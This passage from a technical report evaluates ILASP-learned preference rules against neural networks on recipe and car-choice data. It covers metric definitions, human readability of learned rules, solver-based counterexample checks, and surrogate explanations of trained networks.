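| Nearest neighbours | 73.63% | 67.49% | 73.63% |
| ILASP, 15 selected features | 77.52% | 48.99% | 50.86% |
| ILASP, 5 components | 71.44% | 42.05% | 36.96% |
| ILASP, 20 components | 72.41% | 42.81% | 37.79% |

Precision and recall measure how well a learner does on one label at a time. For the label "uncertain", precision is the share of pairs the learner calls uncertain that really have that label, and recall is the share of uncertain pairs that it finds. The table gives averages over the three labels.

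The readable rules are about five points less accurate than the networks and slightly more accurate than the support vector machine, if we take the accuracy column at face value.

### Running time

The most accurate ILASP runs took 155,306 seconds on average, or about 43 hours. At that rate, learning rules for ten people one after another would take about 18 days. With components as inputs, ILASP took between 6 and 59 seconds.

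The number of attributes doesn't explain this difference, because the slow runs used 15 features and some of the fast ones used 20 components. Fossemò and colleagues think components simplify the problem because they don't carry overlapping information. The lists learned from components were also shorter, averaging about two rules instead of five.

People's answers seem harder to fit than a network's. Using the same 15 features, ILASP took under two hours to imitate the networks, even though it had more training pairs (190 instead of 157). A network's outputs may follow a simpler pattern, with fewer exceptions, than the answers it learned from.

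Both ways of getting a readable list have drawbacks. Rules about real ingredients take nearly two days per person to learn, while rules about components take less than a minute but score five to six points lower and are no longer readable as they stand.

### Do the accuracy figures measure the same thing?

ILASP's accuracy and recall in the table are hard to reconcile, because its recall is almost 27 points lower than its accuracy. The two figures are almost equal for the networks and identical for the support vector machine and nearest neighbours.

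Part of the explanation is that recall can be averaged in different ways. *sklearn.metrics.recall score*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes two. The weighted average counts each label in proportion to how common it is, and always equals accuracy, the share of pairs the learner gets right. The unweighted average counts all three labels equally. The recall figures for the support vector machine and nearest neighbours are evidently weighted averages. ILASP's must have been calculated differently, most likely as an unweighted average.

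The choice between weighted and unweighted recall makes a big difference. On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs are uncertain, so a learner that got every strict preference right and every uncertain pair wrong would have a weighted recall of 82.56%, almost the same as the networks'. Its unweighted recall would be 66.7%, because it would score 100% on two labels and 0% on the third. The gap of more than 30 points between the networks' recall and ILASP's is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better the networks are. The published figures also don't show whether the networks can recognize an uncertain pair.

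Averaging recall differently doesn't solve the whole problem, because ILASP's accuracy is too high for its recall. Suppose the strict preferences are split evenly, so that the first recipe wins in 41.28% of pairs and the second in another 41.28%. An unweighted recall of 50.86% means that the recalls for the three labels add up to 152.58%. Plain accuracy is highest if ILASP earns all of that on the two common labels and none on uncertain pairs, and it then comes to

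0.4128 × 1.5258 ≈ 63%

The reported figure is 77.52%. There are two ways to close the gap.

One possibility is that the labels are very uneven. For plain accuracy to reach 77.52%, at least 68% of the pairs would need to have the same label. A program that always gave that label would then score at least 68%, so ILASP's rules would add less than ten percentage points.

Such an imbalance seems unlikely. The *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* (2022), the published version of the survey data, lists each pair only once, and the order of the recipes should have little to do with which one the person likes. According to the 2022 paper, the researchers chose the people for the ILASP runs partly because their labels were more balanced than others'.

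The other possibility is that ILASP's accuracy is an average over three yes-or-no questions: does the person prefer the first recipe, does the person prefer the second, and is the pair uncertain? A wrong answer then still earns a third of a point. If the person prefers the first recipe and the rules favour the second, the rules are wrong on the first two questions but right that the pair isn't uncertain. So

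averaged accuracy = plain accuracy + (1 − plain accuracy) / 3

and an averaged accuracy of 77.52% corresponds to a plain accuracy of about 66%. On this measure, a program that always gave the same answer would score about 61% if the strict preferences were evenly split.

Neither paper defines accuracy. Fossemò and colleagues say the uncertain pairs affect accuracy less than they affect precision and recall, because accuracy counts "both true positives and true negatives". That description suits yes-or-no questions, but it isn't enough to establish how accuracy was defined.

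Even with the averaged measure, the results require some imbalance among the labels. A plain accuracy of 66% is still three points above the 63% limit, which would be possible if one of the strict labels were more common than the other, or if the ten people in these runs had fewer uncertain pairs than average. The results with components require more imbalance. Their accuracy of 71–72% would become a plain accuracy of 57–59%, and with such low recall, at least 54% of the pairs would need to share a label.

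With components as inputs, ILASP reached a recall of only 37–38%, which is worrying whichever definition of recall is right. A program that always gives the same answer has an unweighted recall of 33.3%, because it is right only on pairs with one of the three labels.

The definition of accuracy affects both the order of the learners and the size of the gap. If all the accuracies are plain, ILASP's best result is five points behind the networks and one point ahead of the support vector machine. If only ILASP's accuracy is averaged, ILASP is about 16 points behind the networks, 10 behind the support vector machine and 7 behind nearest neighbours. The second reading looks more likely, but anyone with the predicted labels could quickly check by counting the correct ones.

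### Other differences between the two learners

The networks' figures are averages over everyone in the survey, but ILASP was so slow that Fossemò and colleagues ran it on only the ten people whose networks were the most accurate. The networks for these ten must have averaged at least the overall 82.72%, and probably more, so a comparison on the same people would show a larger gap. People whose choices are easier for a network to learn may also be easier for ILASP, in which case its accuracy for a typical participant would be lower than for these ten.

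The difference in ingredient detail, by contrast, favors the networks. Their components were blends that included all 36 ingredient classes, while ILASP had only the 12 broader groups. One group, dairy, combines butter, cheese, soft cheese, milk and yogurt. A network could learn that someone loves cheese but can't stand yogurt, but no ILASP rule could express it. Some of ILASP's errors may therefore come from the coarser descriptions and not from the use of rules. But the researchers used coarser descriptions because ILASP couldn't process finer ones in a reasonable time, so this is also a limitation of the method.

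The researchers also limited each list to at most five rules, and with the 15 selected features every list used all five. A sixth rule might have improved the fit, but the running time grows exponentially with the limit.

The networks may also have benefited more than the rules from how the data were split. The researchers split the pairs at random, so each of a person's 21 recipes appeared in about 15 training pairs. A network with thousands of weights can learn roughly where each recipe belongs in the person's ranking without learning why. Five rules about ingredients have much less capacity to do this.

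Some labels were also not independent answers. A participant's lists directly compared only 126 of the 210 pairs, and about 50 of the other labels were inferred from chains of comparisons, so a test label could follow directly from training labels. The car survey used a harder test, which here would mean holding back every pair that involves one recipe. Nobody has tried this with either learner, and the networks' lead might shrink under it.

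The networks' settings came from a search over many combinations, which is another reason for caution. The 2022 paper describes the 82.72% as an average over each model's validation results. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between settings, and a score on data used this way tends to be somewhat too high.

ILASP's own results are not very stable. Ten people with 53 test pairs each give 530 predictions, so chance alone could move its accuracy by three or four points. In the 2022 paper, it scored 73.51% with selected features and slightly higher, 74.87%, with 20 components. In the later paper, selected features were ahead by five points, but the researchers had changed how they selected features, among other things. A difference of a few points between two versions of the method is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

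These differences make it hard to measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules. The networks probably predict choices between familiar recipes better than ILASP does, by at least five points and perhaps by more than fifteen. For recipes a person has never compared, there is no evidence about which predicts better.

### A comparison on kidney allocation

More recent work has compared readable models on higher-stakes choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses pairs of hypothetical patients who both need a kidney. Four features describe each patient: the number of dependents, the years of life the transplant would add, the years spent waiting, and the number of crimes committed. In one of its datasets, five simulated decision-makers each choose between patients in 1,000 pairs, following rules of thumb that people had described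 in earlier interviews about such decisions.

The study proposes a model built to resemble how people make these decisions and compares it with other learners, including decision trees and logistic models, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The model achieved high accuracy across the datasets.

On data like these, ILASP would have few candidate rules to consider because there are only four features, but it would have to handle 1,000 pairs, more than six times as many as it had for each person in the recipe study. The true rules of the simulated decision-makers are known, unlike those of real diners, so a tester could check whether a learner had found the reason for a choice as well as whether it had predicted the choice correctly.

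## Can the learned rules be checked by reading them?

Nobody knows a real buyer's true rules, so a tester can't compare the learned rules with them. But the buyer can read the learned rules and object to anything that looks wrong. How many mistakes the buyer catches depends on which mistakes are visible in the rules and whether the buyer interprets the rules correctly.

### What a reader can see

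The car rules show which attributes affect the ranking, in which direction, and in what order of importance. A buyer who wanted a powerful engine would see that "the smaller the engine, the better" is wrong, and a buyer who cared more about the gearbox than about fuel would see that the order is wrong.

The ranking depends only on the attributes in the rules, so changing any other attribute leaves it the same. An auditor who wants to know whether a list of rules for ranking job applicants uses their age only has to look for age in the rules.

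Omissions are harder to notice than wrong rules, because the reader has to think of what is missing. The ILASP documentation has three rules for ranking a traveller's journeys, used earlier in this report: as few dangerous walks as possible, then as few buses, then as little walking. Each sounds reasonable, but none covers bicycles. A journey made entirely by bicycle therefore incurs no penalty, however long or dangerous the route, and no other journey can rank above it.

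### What reading can miss

Rules that sound reasonable one at a time can give strange results together. Under the same three rules, a walk of 30,000 through safe areas (30 kilometres, if the distances are in metres) ranks above a single bus ride, because the rules compare the number of buses before walking distance. A ten-metre walk through an area with a crime rating of 4 ranks below any number of bus rides. If the traveller never had to choose between such journeys, nothing in the training data would have corrected the rules.

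The car list has a milder version of the same problem. Despite the rule that sedans are better than SUVs, the SUV wins 140 of the 400 possible comparisons between a sedan and an SUV. In 100 of them, the SUV is a hybrid and the sedan is not. In the other 40, both cars use the same fuel, the sedan has a manual gearbox, and the SUV has the smaller engine. A reader can easily work out the result for one pair but is unlikely to do so for hundreds.

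Reading is also a weak check when a rule uses one attribute in place of another that the data lack. In the recipe study, ILASP had a single attribute for seafood, covering sea fish, lake fish, molluscs and shellfish. Suppose someone avoids shellfish because of an allergy, and ILASP learns "the less seafood, the better". The person may well agree with this rule because it matches the dishes they turned down, and not think of the baked sea bass they would have enjoyed. The same happens when "few buses" stands in for "cheap".

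Other lists may fit the choices equally well, so it helps to read more than one. Law and colleagues print the car list from only one of the ten training rounds for that buyer. Comparing the lists from all ten would be an easy extra check. A rule that disappears when ILASP trains without four or five of the answers has little support. Even if all ten lists were identical, a different list could still fit equally well, because every round uses the same few cars.

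### Misreading the notation

The reader also has to know the notation, and even specialists make errors reading it. Fossemò and colleagues recommend ILASP partly because its rules are easy to read, but their own explanations of the rules contain several mistakes.

One mistake is in the paper's introduction to weak constraints, which describes the solver as minimizing the cost at level 1 first and using level 2 to break ties. A few sentences later, the paper correctly compares two costs by the highest level at which they differ, as the ASP standard and ILASP do.

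Their example has three optional facts: *a* has a penalty of 1 at level 2, *b* has a penalty of 3 at level 1, and *c* has a reward of 1 at level 2. Choosing *c* alone is best whichever level comes first, so the example doesn't reveal the conflict. But choosing *b* and *c* together is better than choosing nothing if level 2 comes first, and worse if level 1 does. The two readings rank 5 of the 28 pairs of answer sets differently.

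With the car rules, starting from level 1 would reverse 245 of the 780 pairs. The four cars in the earlier table would rank D, B, A, C instead of A, B, C, D, which puts the only car that isn't a hybrid first instead of last.

The layout can mislead as well. Law and colleagues print the most important car rule at the top. Fossemò and colleagues print a list of recipe rules with level 1 at the top, so the most important rule is at the bottom. From most to least important, that list comes to this:

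1. The less dairy in first courses, the better.
2. The less stewing, the better.
3. The more difficult the recipe, the better.
4. The more meat, the better.
5. The more vegetables, the better.

Someone who read the printed version from top to bottom would think this person cares most about vegetables, but vegetables matter only if two recipes tie on everything else. The paper's English summary is also ambiguous. The rule penalizes stewing in every recipe, but the summary describes "the use of stewing and dairies in first-course recipes" as penalized, which could mean that stewing counts only in first courses.

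It is also easy to mistake the direction of a learned preference. Fossemò and colleagues warn about ILASP's reversed comparison signs, but they seem to get the direction wrong in a small example of their own. Three items have values of 1, 2 and 3 for an attribute *p*. In the ordering examples, the item with the value 2 is best, followed by 1 and then 3. They summarize the learned rule as "the higher the value of p, the better", which would put the item with the value 3 first.

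The scores show that ILASP can't have returned a rule that simply rewards high values. Such a rule gets two of the three orderings wrong, with a penalty of 2 for each, and has one condition, so it scores 5, the same as an empty list. A rule that rewards low values also has one condition but gets only the third ordering wrong, with a penalty of 1, so it scores 2, and no list in the hypothesis space scores lower. The most likely explanation is that a higher value means a higher cost, and that the English summary reversed this.

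These slips can mislead anyone who relies on the paper's explanation to judge the rules. They don't affect what ILASP learns, because the solver applies the same definition regardless of how the paper describes it.

### Comparing the rules with people's stated tastes

Fossemò and colleagues have a check that doesn't require the participants to read any rules. Besides sorting recipes, participants rated ingredients, cooking methods and a few other attributes from 1 to 10. The researchers turned these ratings into a second list of rules and measured how often it agreed with the learned one. It works like this:

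1. Take each attribute that appears in the learned rules.
2. Look up the person's rating of that attribute.
3. Write a new rule that makes the attribute a cost if the rating is low and a reward if it is high. More extreme ratings go to higher priority levels.
4. Compare pairs of recipes under both lists and count how often the results match.

Suppose the learned list has one rule, "the less browning, the better". If the person rated browning 3, the new rule also ranks recipes with less browning higher, so the two lists give the same result for every pair of recipes. If the person rated it 7, the new rule ranks recipes with more browning higher, so the lists give opposite results for any two recipes that differ in browning.

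Agreement was 60.13% for rules that ILASP learned from people's own choices using the 15 selected features. This is not much better than chance, since tossing a coin for each pair would give about 50% if neither list produced any ties. The figure may instead be an average over three yes-or-no questions, which was the likelier reading of this study's accuracy figures. In that case, the two lists gave the same result for only about 40% of pairs.

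Rules learned from components did about as well on this measure, with agreement between 54% and 63%. When ILASP imitated the neural networks instead of learning from people's choices, agreement was 71% with 45 training pairs, 61% with 105 and 64% with 190. Agreement may have dropped after 45 pairs because the lists grew from about four rules to five, and each extra rule is another chance to disagree, rather than because the rules got worse.

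The score can detect a wrong direction or a wrong order, but it can't detect missing attributes, which is a serious limitation. The second list contains only attributes that the learned list already uses, so if ILASP misses the ingredient a person hates most, the second list leaves it out too. A single rule in the right direction gets a perfect score, however many other attributes are missing.

The way ratings become priorities is also questionable. The published formula gives these results:

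| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or reward | cost | cost | cost | cost | reward | reward | reward | reward | reward | reward |
| Priority level | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers intended the levels to run from 1 to 5, but a rating of 10 produces level 6. Likes also outrank dislikes. If someone rates cheese 10 and seafood 1, the second list ranks whichever dish has more cheese higher, even if it is so full of seafood that the person might refuse to eat it.

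Some of the survey questions don't fit the formula either. Participants rated whether they prefer simple cuisine to elaborate cuisine. If that rating goes into the formula unchanged, someone who loves simple food gets a rule that rewards difficulty. Another question was whether they are willing to wait for a dish that takes a long time to prepare. A high rating would become a reward for long preparation, even though someone who is willing to wait doesn't necessarily want to.

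The survey also let people name combinations they feel differently about. For example, someone may like fish and frying but dislike fried fish. The formula makes one rule per attribute, so it would reward fried fish twice.

The paper's worked example puts a rating of 7 at level 2, although the formula gives level 3, and it swaps the labels for "first recipe preferred" and "second recipe preferred". Neither slip changes the conclusion of the example, which involves only one rule.

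Agreement of 60% is therefore hard to interpret. The learned rules may be wrong about these people, the formula may misrepresent their ratings, or people may choose dishes for reasons that don't show up in their ratings of single ingredients. The score would be more informative alongside the rate at which the rating-based rules match the same person's actual choices between recipes.

A more direct test would be to show people their own rules and ask whether they agree. Fossemò and colleagues leave this to future work. They plan to have a parser or a large language model translate the rules into everyday language, so that people without training can judge them.

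### Can people understand and apply learned rules?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned do better than people who study only the examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this test because it lets researchers check by experiment whether an explanation is clear.

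In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such experiment with rules from an ILP system. They invented a chemistry problem with the same structure as the relation between grandparents and grandchildren. Twenty-two students tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

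Another of their experiments shows that people can apply a rule without knowing what it means. Seventy-eight students read short programs that defined family relations under the uninformative name `p`. They answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation. For the program that defined "grandfather", 46 students gave a wrong name but still averaged 5.15 out of 7 on the questions. A person checking learned preferences could similarly confirm that a few familiar pairs come out right and miss what the list implies for the rest.

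The students struggled most with "ancestor", which takes only four short rules but is defined in terms of itself, so length was not the main source of difficulty. Those who gave it a wrong name averaged only 3.08. Weak constraints aren't defined in terms of themselves, so they shouldn't cause this difficulty.

Correct rules can even make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands so that participants wouldn't recognize it. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. They compared 29 online participants who saw these explanations with 29 who saw only examples and the right answers. The explanations helped with wins in two moves and made no difference to wins in one. For wins in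 three moves, the participants who saw the explanations did worse than they had before seeing them.

Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than working out the answer unaided. The rule for winning in one move saved no effort, and the rule for winning in three was too long, at seven clauses when written out in full. Judging by the strategies participants described afterwards, the online group could manage about two clauses and a group of students about four. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up, links the limit to working memory.

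The car list has four rules and most of the recipe lists have five, which would already give many readers trouble if the same limits applied. The limits may not apply here, though, because the clauses in the game build on one another, while each weak constraint makes sense on its own.

Ranking the rules by importance may make them harder to understand. Muggleton and colleagues summarize a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, who compared two kinds of classification rules: decision lists, where each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, and decision sets, where each rule applies independently. People who read decision sets answered questions faster and more accurately, and they were three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words. Weak constraints at different levels work much like a decision list.

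In a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, also summarized by Muggleton and colleagues, readers were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats tested. A table of costs with a column for each level, like the earlier one for the four cars, might therefore be easier to check than the rules themselves.

A newer trial is relevant to the plan to have a language model translate the rules. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used an ILP system to learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Language models then explained the strategy in plain English, and the researchers checked the explanations for errors. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 saw these explanations, 42 saw short ones written by experts, and 40 saw neither. The groups' results did not differ significantly on circuits or on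 two related tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done well at the start, the experts' explanations helped with circuits and the language models' did not. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and the group was small. Still, language models acting as judges rated the longer machine-written explanations highly, so someone who relied on those ratings would have expected an improvement that didn't happen. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better.

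None of these experiments used weak constraints; their rules defined relations or strategies. The participants in the 2018 study also all knew the logic language Prolog, unlike most people choosing a car or a recipe. Finally, the experiments tested whether people can apply correct rules. Checking a learned list requires noticing when a rule is wrong, and people who are good at following rules may not be good at that.

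### Asking a solver for counterexamples

A solver can help the reader find strange results. Because the rules are in a formal language, it can search all possible options for a pair that the rules rank in a way the person has ruled out.

Suppose the car buyer adds a requirement: if two cars use the same fuel, never prefer one whose engine is at least two litres larger. Whether the four rules respect this isn't obvious from reading them. The user can find out with the following program, which gives engine sizes in tenths of a litre:

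```
% Any two cars
car(a). car(b).
size(25). size(35). size(45). size(55). size(62).
1 { fuel(C, 1..2) } 1 :- car(C).
1 { body(C, 1..2) } 1 :- car(C).
1 { transmission(C, 1..2) } 1 :- car(C).
1 { engine_cap(C, E) : size(E) } 1 :- car(C).
```

% Their costs under the four rules
auto_sedan(C) :- body(C, 1), transmission(C, 2).
cost(C, 4, F-1) :- fuel(C, F).
cost(C, 3, -1)  :- auto_sedan(C).
cost(C, 3, 0)   :- car(C), not auto_sedan(C).
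cost(C, 2, E)   :- engine_cap(C, E).
cost(C, 1, B-2) :- body(C, B).

% Car a wins if it has the lower cost at the highest level where the costs differ
differ(L) :- cost(a, L, X), cost(b, L, Y), X != Y.
a_wins :- L = #max { M : differ(M) },
          cost(a, L, X), cost(b, L, Y), X < Y.

% Keep only the pairs that break the requirement
same_fuel :- fuel(a, F), fuel(b, F).
:- not a_wins.
:- not same_fuel.
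:- engine_cap(a, X), engine_cap(b, Y), X < Y + 20.
```

The lines with `1 { … } 1` give each car exactly one value for each attribute, so without the last three lines the program would have an answer set for every possible pair of cars. Those last lines are hard constraints that exclude every pair except those in which car *a* wins, both cars use the same fuel, and *a* has an engine at least two litres larger. Any answer set that remains is a counterexample.

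There are 30 such pairs. In one, a hybrid automatic sedan with a 6.2-litre engine beats a hybrid manual sedan with a 2.5-litre engine. The winner is an automatic sedan in all 30 because the rule about automatic sedans is the only one that comes between the rules about fuel and engine size.

The buyer now has to decide whether to change the rules or the requirement. If the requirement stands, the user could swap levels 2 and 3, so that engine size comes before automatic sedans. The same query then has no answer set, which proves that no pair of cars breaks the requirement. But the swap also reverses 30 other pairs that the buyer never objected to, in which the automatic sedan's engine is larger by less than two litres. It would be safer to show the buyer some of the counterexamples, record the answers as new ordering examples, and run ILASP again.

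A similar query can compare two lists, such as one with the rule "hybrids first" and one with "hybrid automatics first", which the car survey doesn't distinguish. If the other three rules stay the same, the lists give different results for 160 of the 780 possible pairs, each of which includes a manual hybrid. The solver can return one of these pairs as the next question for the buyer. The query only works if the user already has a second list to compare.

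A short script could check all 780 pairs. For recipes, even if each were described only by which of the 12 ingredient groups and 9 cooking methods it included, there would be about 2 million possible recipes and 2 trillion pairs. A solver can rule out large groups of pairs at once, although a difficult query could still take a long time. Specialized tools can answer similar questions about small neural networks, but with rules, a counterexample points to a particular rule, which the user can read and change.

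The user still has to give a finite description of which options are possible. For journeys, this means setting a maximum distance. If the description is too broad, the solver may return options that nobody will ever face, such as a car that no company makes. If it is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some real options.

The user also has to think of the requirement, and someone who has never considered bicycles won't ask about them. The user can instead ask the solver for the best and worst options. For the car rules, the best is a hybrid automatic sedan with a 2.5-litre engine, and the worst is a non-hybrid SUV with a 6.2-litre engine and either gearbox. For the journey rules, very long bicycle rides would appear among the best options, and the traveller would probably notice. But since the program contains no prices, no query can reveal that the traveller avoided buses because of the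 fare.

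## Can rules explain a neural preference model that is already trained?

Neural networks and other opaque preference models contain no rules for a person to read or a solver to search, but ILASP can learn readable rules that imitate them. The user runs the unchanged network on a sample of pairs and gives ILASP the network's outputs as if they were a person's choices. The list of rules that ILASP returns is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of pairs for which it gives the same result as the network.

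Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistakes, such as wrongly predicting that someone prefers beef stew to carbonara.

Three researchers from the recipe study had earlier used ILASP to imitate support vector machines. Fossemò and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, which are more complex and now more widely used. They chose ILASP over Aleph, which other researchers had used to build surrogates, partly because ILASP had produced better results on preference data.

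### What counts as an explanation

Fossemò and colleagues adapt their definition from LIME, a 2016 method for explaining single predictions. A list of rules *T* explains a network *f* on a region *A*, which is a set of possible pairs, if it meets two conditions:

error(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ the lowest error of any list in the hypothesis space + *ε*

complexity(*T*) ≤ *κ*

The error measures how badly the list imitates the network on the region, and the complexity could be the number of rules. The user chooses the tolerance *ε* and the limit *κ*. For a *global* surrogate, the region covers all pairs on which people will use the network. For a *local* surrogate, it covers only pairs that closely resemble one pair.

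The first condition compares a list only with other lists, so a short enough list could count as an explanation even if it disagreed with the network on half of all pairs, as long as no other list did better. Whether it is a good explanation depends on its fidelity to the network.

### One list for all pairs

For each of the ten people whose networks were the most accurate, Fossemò and colleagues built global surrogates like this:

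1. Sample 45, 105 or 190 pairs of recipes.
2. Run the person's network on each pair.
3. Turn each output into an ordering example with `<`, `>` or `=` and a penalty of 1.
4. Run ILASP, which returns at most five rules.
5. Compare the rules with the network on 105 other pairs.

They repeated this with recipes described by all the features, by selected features, or by components, which are statistical combinations of features. The table gives the average fidelity.

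| Description of the recipes | 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 66.60% | 71.62% | 64.95% |
| 15 selected features | 68.19% | 73.65% | 65.78% |
| 34 selected features | 67.68% | 71.81% | 65.59% |
| 5 components | 70.98% | 71.81% | 67.17% |
| 10 components | 70.22% | 72.44% | 69.33% |
| 15 components | 68.95% | 70.22% | 66.92% |
| 20 components | 69.02% | 71.11% | 65.71% |

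Even the best surrogates disagree with the network on about a quarter of pairs. If fidelity is an average over three yes-or-no questions, like the accuracy figures discussed earlier, the rules and the network agree on only about 47% to 60% of pairs.

In their first study of neural networks, in 2022, Fossemò and colleagues reported a fidelity of 63% to 72% with 190 training pairs. They admitted that the results were not very good, but also called them encouraging in their conclusion.

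When Fossemò and colleagues raised the limit on the number of rules from one to five, fidelity rose by about 11 to 13 points, but precision and recall mostly fell. This is probably because each extra rule can separate two recipes that would otherwise tie, so a longer list gets more of the strict preferences right but predicts "uncertain" less often.

### Why more training pairs made the imitation worse

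In every row of the table, fidelity is higher with 105 pairs than with 45, but with 190 pairs it falls below its level at 45. A learner normally improves with more examples.

To find the cause, Fossemò and colleagues measured how similar each sample was to the pairs used to train the networks. The 105 pairs were more similar than the 190 pairs. They think a network makes more errors on unfamiliar pairs, so ILASP had less consistent outputs to learn from. They also think the difference in similarity was a coincidence, since they chose the pairs at random.

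The network's errors alone wouldn't lower fidelity, because the surrogate only has to match the network's outputs, whether or not they are correct. The explanation works only if the outputs for unfamiliar pairs also follow a less regular pattern, which rules can't capture as easily. This is plausible because each network learned from one person's answers about 21 recipes, and that person ranked both recipes in only 210 of the 4,950 possible pairs of the hundred recipes, or about 4%.

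But the drop could also be due to which recipes were sampled. The sample sizes of 45, 105 and 190 are the numbers of pairs that 10, 15 and 20 recipes can form. In the 2022 study, Fossemò and colleagues picked recipes at random and built pairs from them, with no recipe in both the training and test sets. If they did the same in the later study, the 190-pair sample had only five more recipes than the 105-pair sample, and an unusual selection of 20 could easily give worse results than a typical selection of 15. The seven rows of the table don't rule this out, because they appear to use the same samples. Averaging the results over several samples of each size would show whether more pairs make the surrogate worse.

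Some disagreements between the rules and the network may remain no matter how many pairs are used. A list of weak constraints always gives a consistent ranking, but the network's design doesn't force its outputs to be consistent. It could predict that someone prefers carbonara to stew when carbonara comes first in the pair, and stew to carbonara when the order is reversed, and no list of weak constraints can match both predictions. A tester could measure how often this happens by running the network on every pair in both orders.

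### Reading a surrogate

In the 2022 paper, Fossemò and colleagues give an example of a list that ILASP might learn from a network. From most to least important, it comes to this:

1. Boiled first courses are good.
2. Dishes cooked in the oven are good.
3. Steamed dishes are good.
4. The less meat, the better.
5. The longer the preparation, the better.

The list describes the network, although it is presented as what the user likes. On average, the network was wrong about one in six of the choices held back from its training. If a user who loves meat sees the fourth rule, the network may have learned the wrong preference, or the surrogate may have misrepresented a network that was right. The user can't tell which from the list. To find out, someone would have to run the network on pairs that differ only in how much meat they contain.

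### One list for a single pair

A local surrogate answers a narrower question, such as why the network predicts that someone prefers carbonara to beef stew. Fossemò and colleagues built them like this:

1. Choose the pair to explain.
2. Make 45, 105 or 190 altered copies of it by adding random noise to the features of both recipes.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Turn the outputs into ordering examples, with penalties that depend on how far each copy is from the original pair.
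5. Run ILASP, then check whether its rules give the same result as the network for the original pair, which was not among the training examples.

They chose 100 pairs for each of the ten people, so most settings involved a thousand separate explanations. The noise followed a bell curve, with standard deviations of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They had already rescaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 across recipes. If preparation times had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, noise of 0.1 would typically change a recipe's time by about three minutes, and noise of 0.001 by about two seconds. ILASP accepts only whole numbers, so they multiplied the features by 10, 100 or 1,000 so that rounding wouldn't erase such small changes.

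The penalties in step 4 seem to be reversed. Fossemò and colleagues wanted ILASP to give priority to the copies closest to the original, but they set each penalty equal to the copy's distance from it, so mistakes on the most distant copies get the largest penalties. The effect may be small, because random changes to many features at once tend to put most copies at similar distances, but closer copies should still get larger penalties.

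These are the results with 105 copies of each pair and 15 selected features:

| Noise | Fidelity | Recall | Average number of rules | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.82% | 36.60% | 2.57 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 86.09% | 67.02% | 1.43 | 192 |
| 0.01 | 96.77% | 66.05% | 1.06 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 98.06% | 68.43% | 1.00 | 3.9 |

With noise of 1, the copies vary about as much as the recipes do, and the local surrogates are no more faithful than the global ones. Fidelity rises to 84–86% with noise of 0.1, depending on the number of copies, and to about 98% with noise of 0.001.

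Fossemò and colleagues consider noise of 0.1 the best compromise. With that noise and 190 copies, each explanation takes about 402 seconds. Explaining 105 pairs one by one would take almost 12 hours, while a single global surrogate takes less than two hours to learn and applies to any pair. They conclude that global surrogates are more efficient and local ones more effective.

### What a fidelity of 98% means

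A global surrogate rule list has to match the network on 105 new pairs, while a local one has to match it on a single pair and is trained only on slightly altered copies of that pair.

When the noise is very small, this test is almost impossible to fail. A network usually gives the same output for a pair of recipes and for a copy that differs by a few seconds of preparation time. Nearly all the copies therefore have the same label as the original, so a program that always gave the most common label would also score close to 100% without explaining anything.

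The rules may explain little more than that program does. Suppose the network prefers carbonara to beef stew in all 105 copies. Carbonara contains more pasta, involves less stewing and takes less time to prepare. A rule based on any one of these differences, such as "the more pasta, the better", fits every copy with one condition and so has the best possible score of 1. The same is true of almost any other feature that differs between the recipes. ILASP returns only one of these rules. That rule correctly describes a difference between the two dishes, but the network's output may depend on a different one.

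ILASP can narrow down the reason only if some copies differ enough from the original to change the network's output. If the network switched its preference to the stew whenever the stew's preparation time fell below an hour, and changes to the other features made no difference, ILASP would have evidence for the rule about time. Larger noise produces more of these informative copies but also makes the network harder to imitate, which partly explains why fidelity is lower at high noise than at low noise.

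Agreement with people's own ratings of ingredients and cooking methods is consistent with this. It fell from 64% to 58% when noise was reduced from 0.1 to 0.001, although fidelity rose by 12 points. Fossemò and colleagues suggest that lists learned from such a small neighbourhood fit it too closely.

Fidelity also depends heavily on which features ILASP receives. With noise of 0.1 and 105 copies, fidelity was 80% with all the features, 86% with 15 selected features and 94% with 34. Fossemò and colleagues think that selection helps by removing features that matter little to a particular choice. This could explain why selected features gave higher fidelity than the full set, but not why 34 features did much better than 15.

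### The missing explanations

The averages leave out the 5–10% of pairs for which ILASP returned an empty list. In these cases, nearly all the training pairs were ties. Noise makes ties even harder to fit because it gives the recipes in each copy slightly different numbers, so a rule that adds up a feature's value will usually rank one above the other.

Fossemò and colleagues left these cases out because it was unclear how to test an empty list. But by their own definition an empty list makes every pair a tie, so it can be tested. It is right whenever the network labels the original pair "uncertain", which is likely if nearly all the copies have that label. Including these cases might therefore have raised the average fidelity. In the worst case, with every empty list wrong, the average would fall from 98% to between 88% and 93%.

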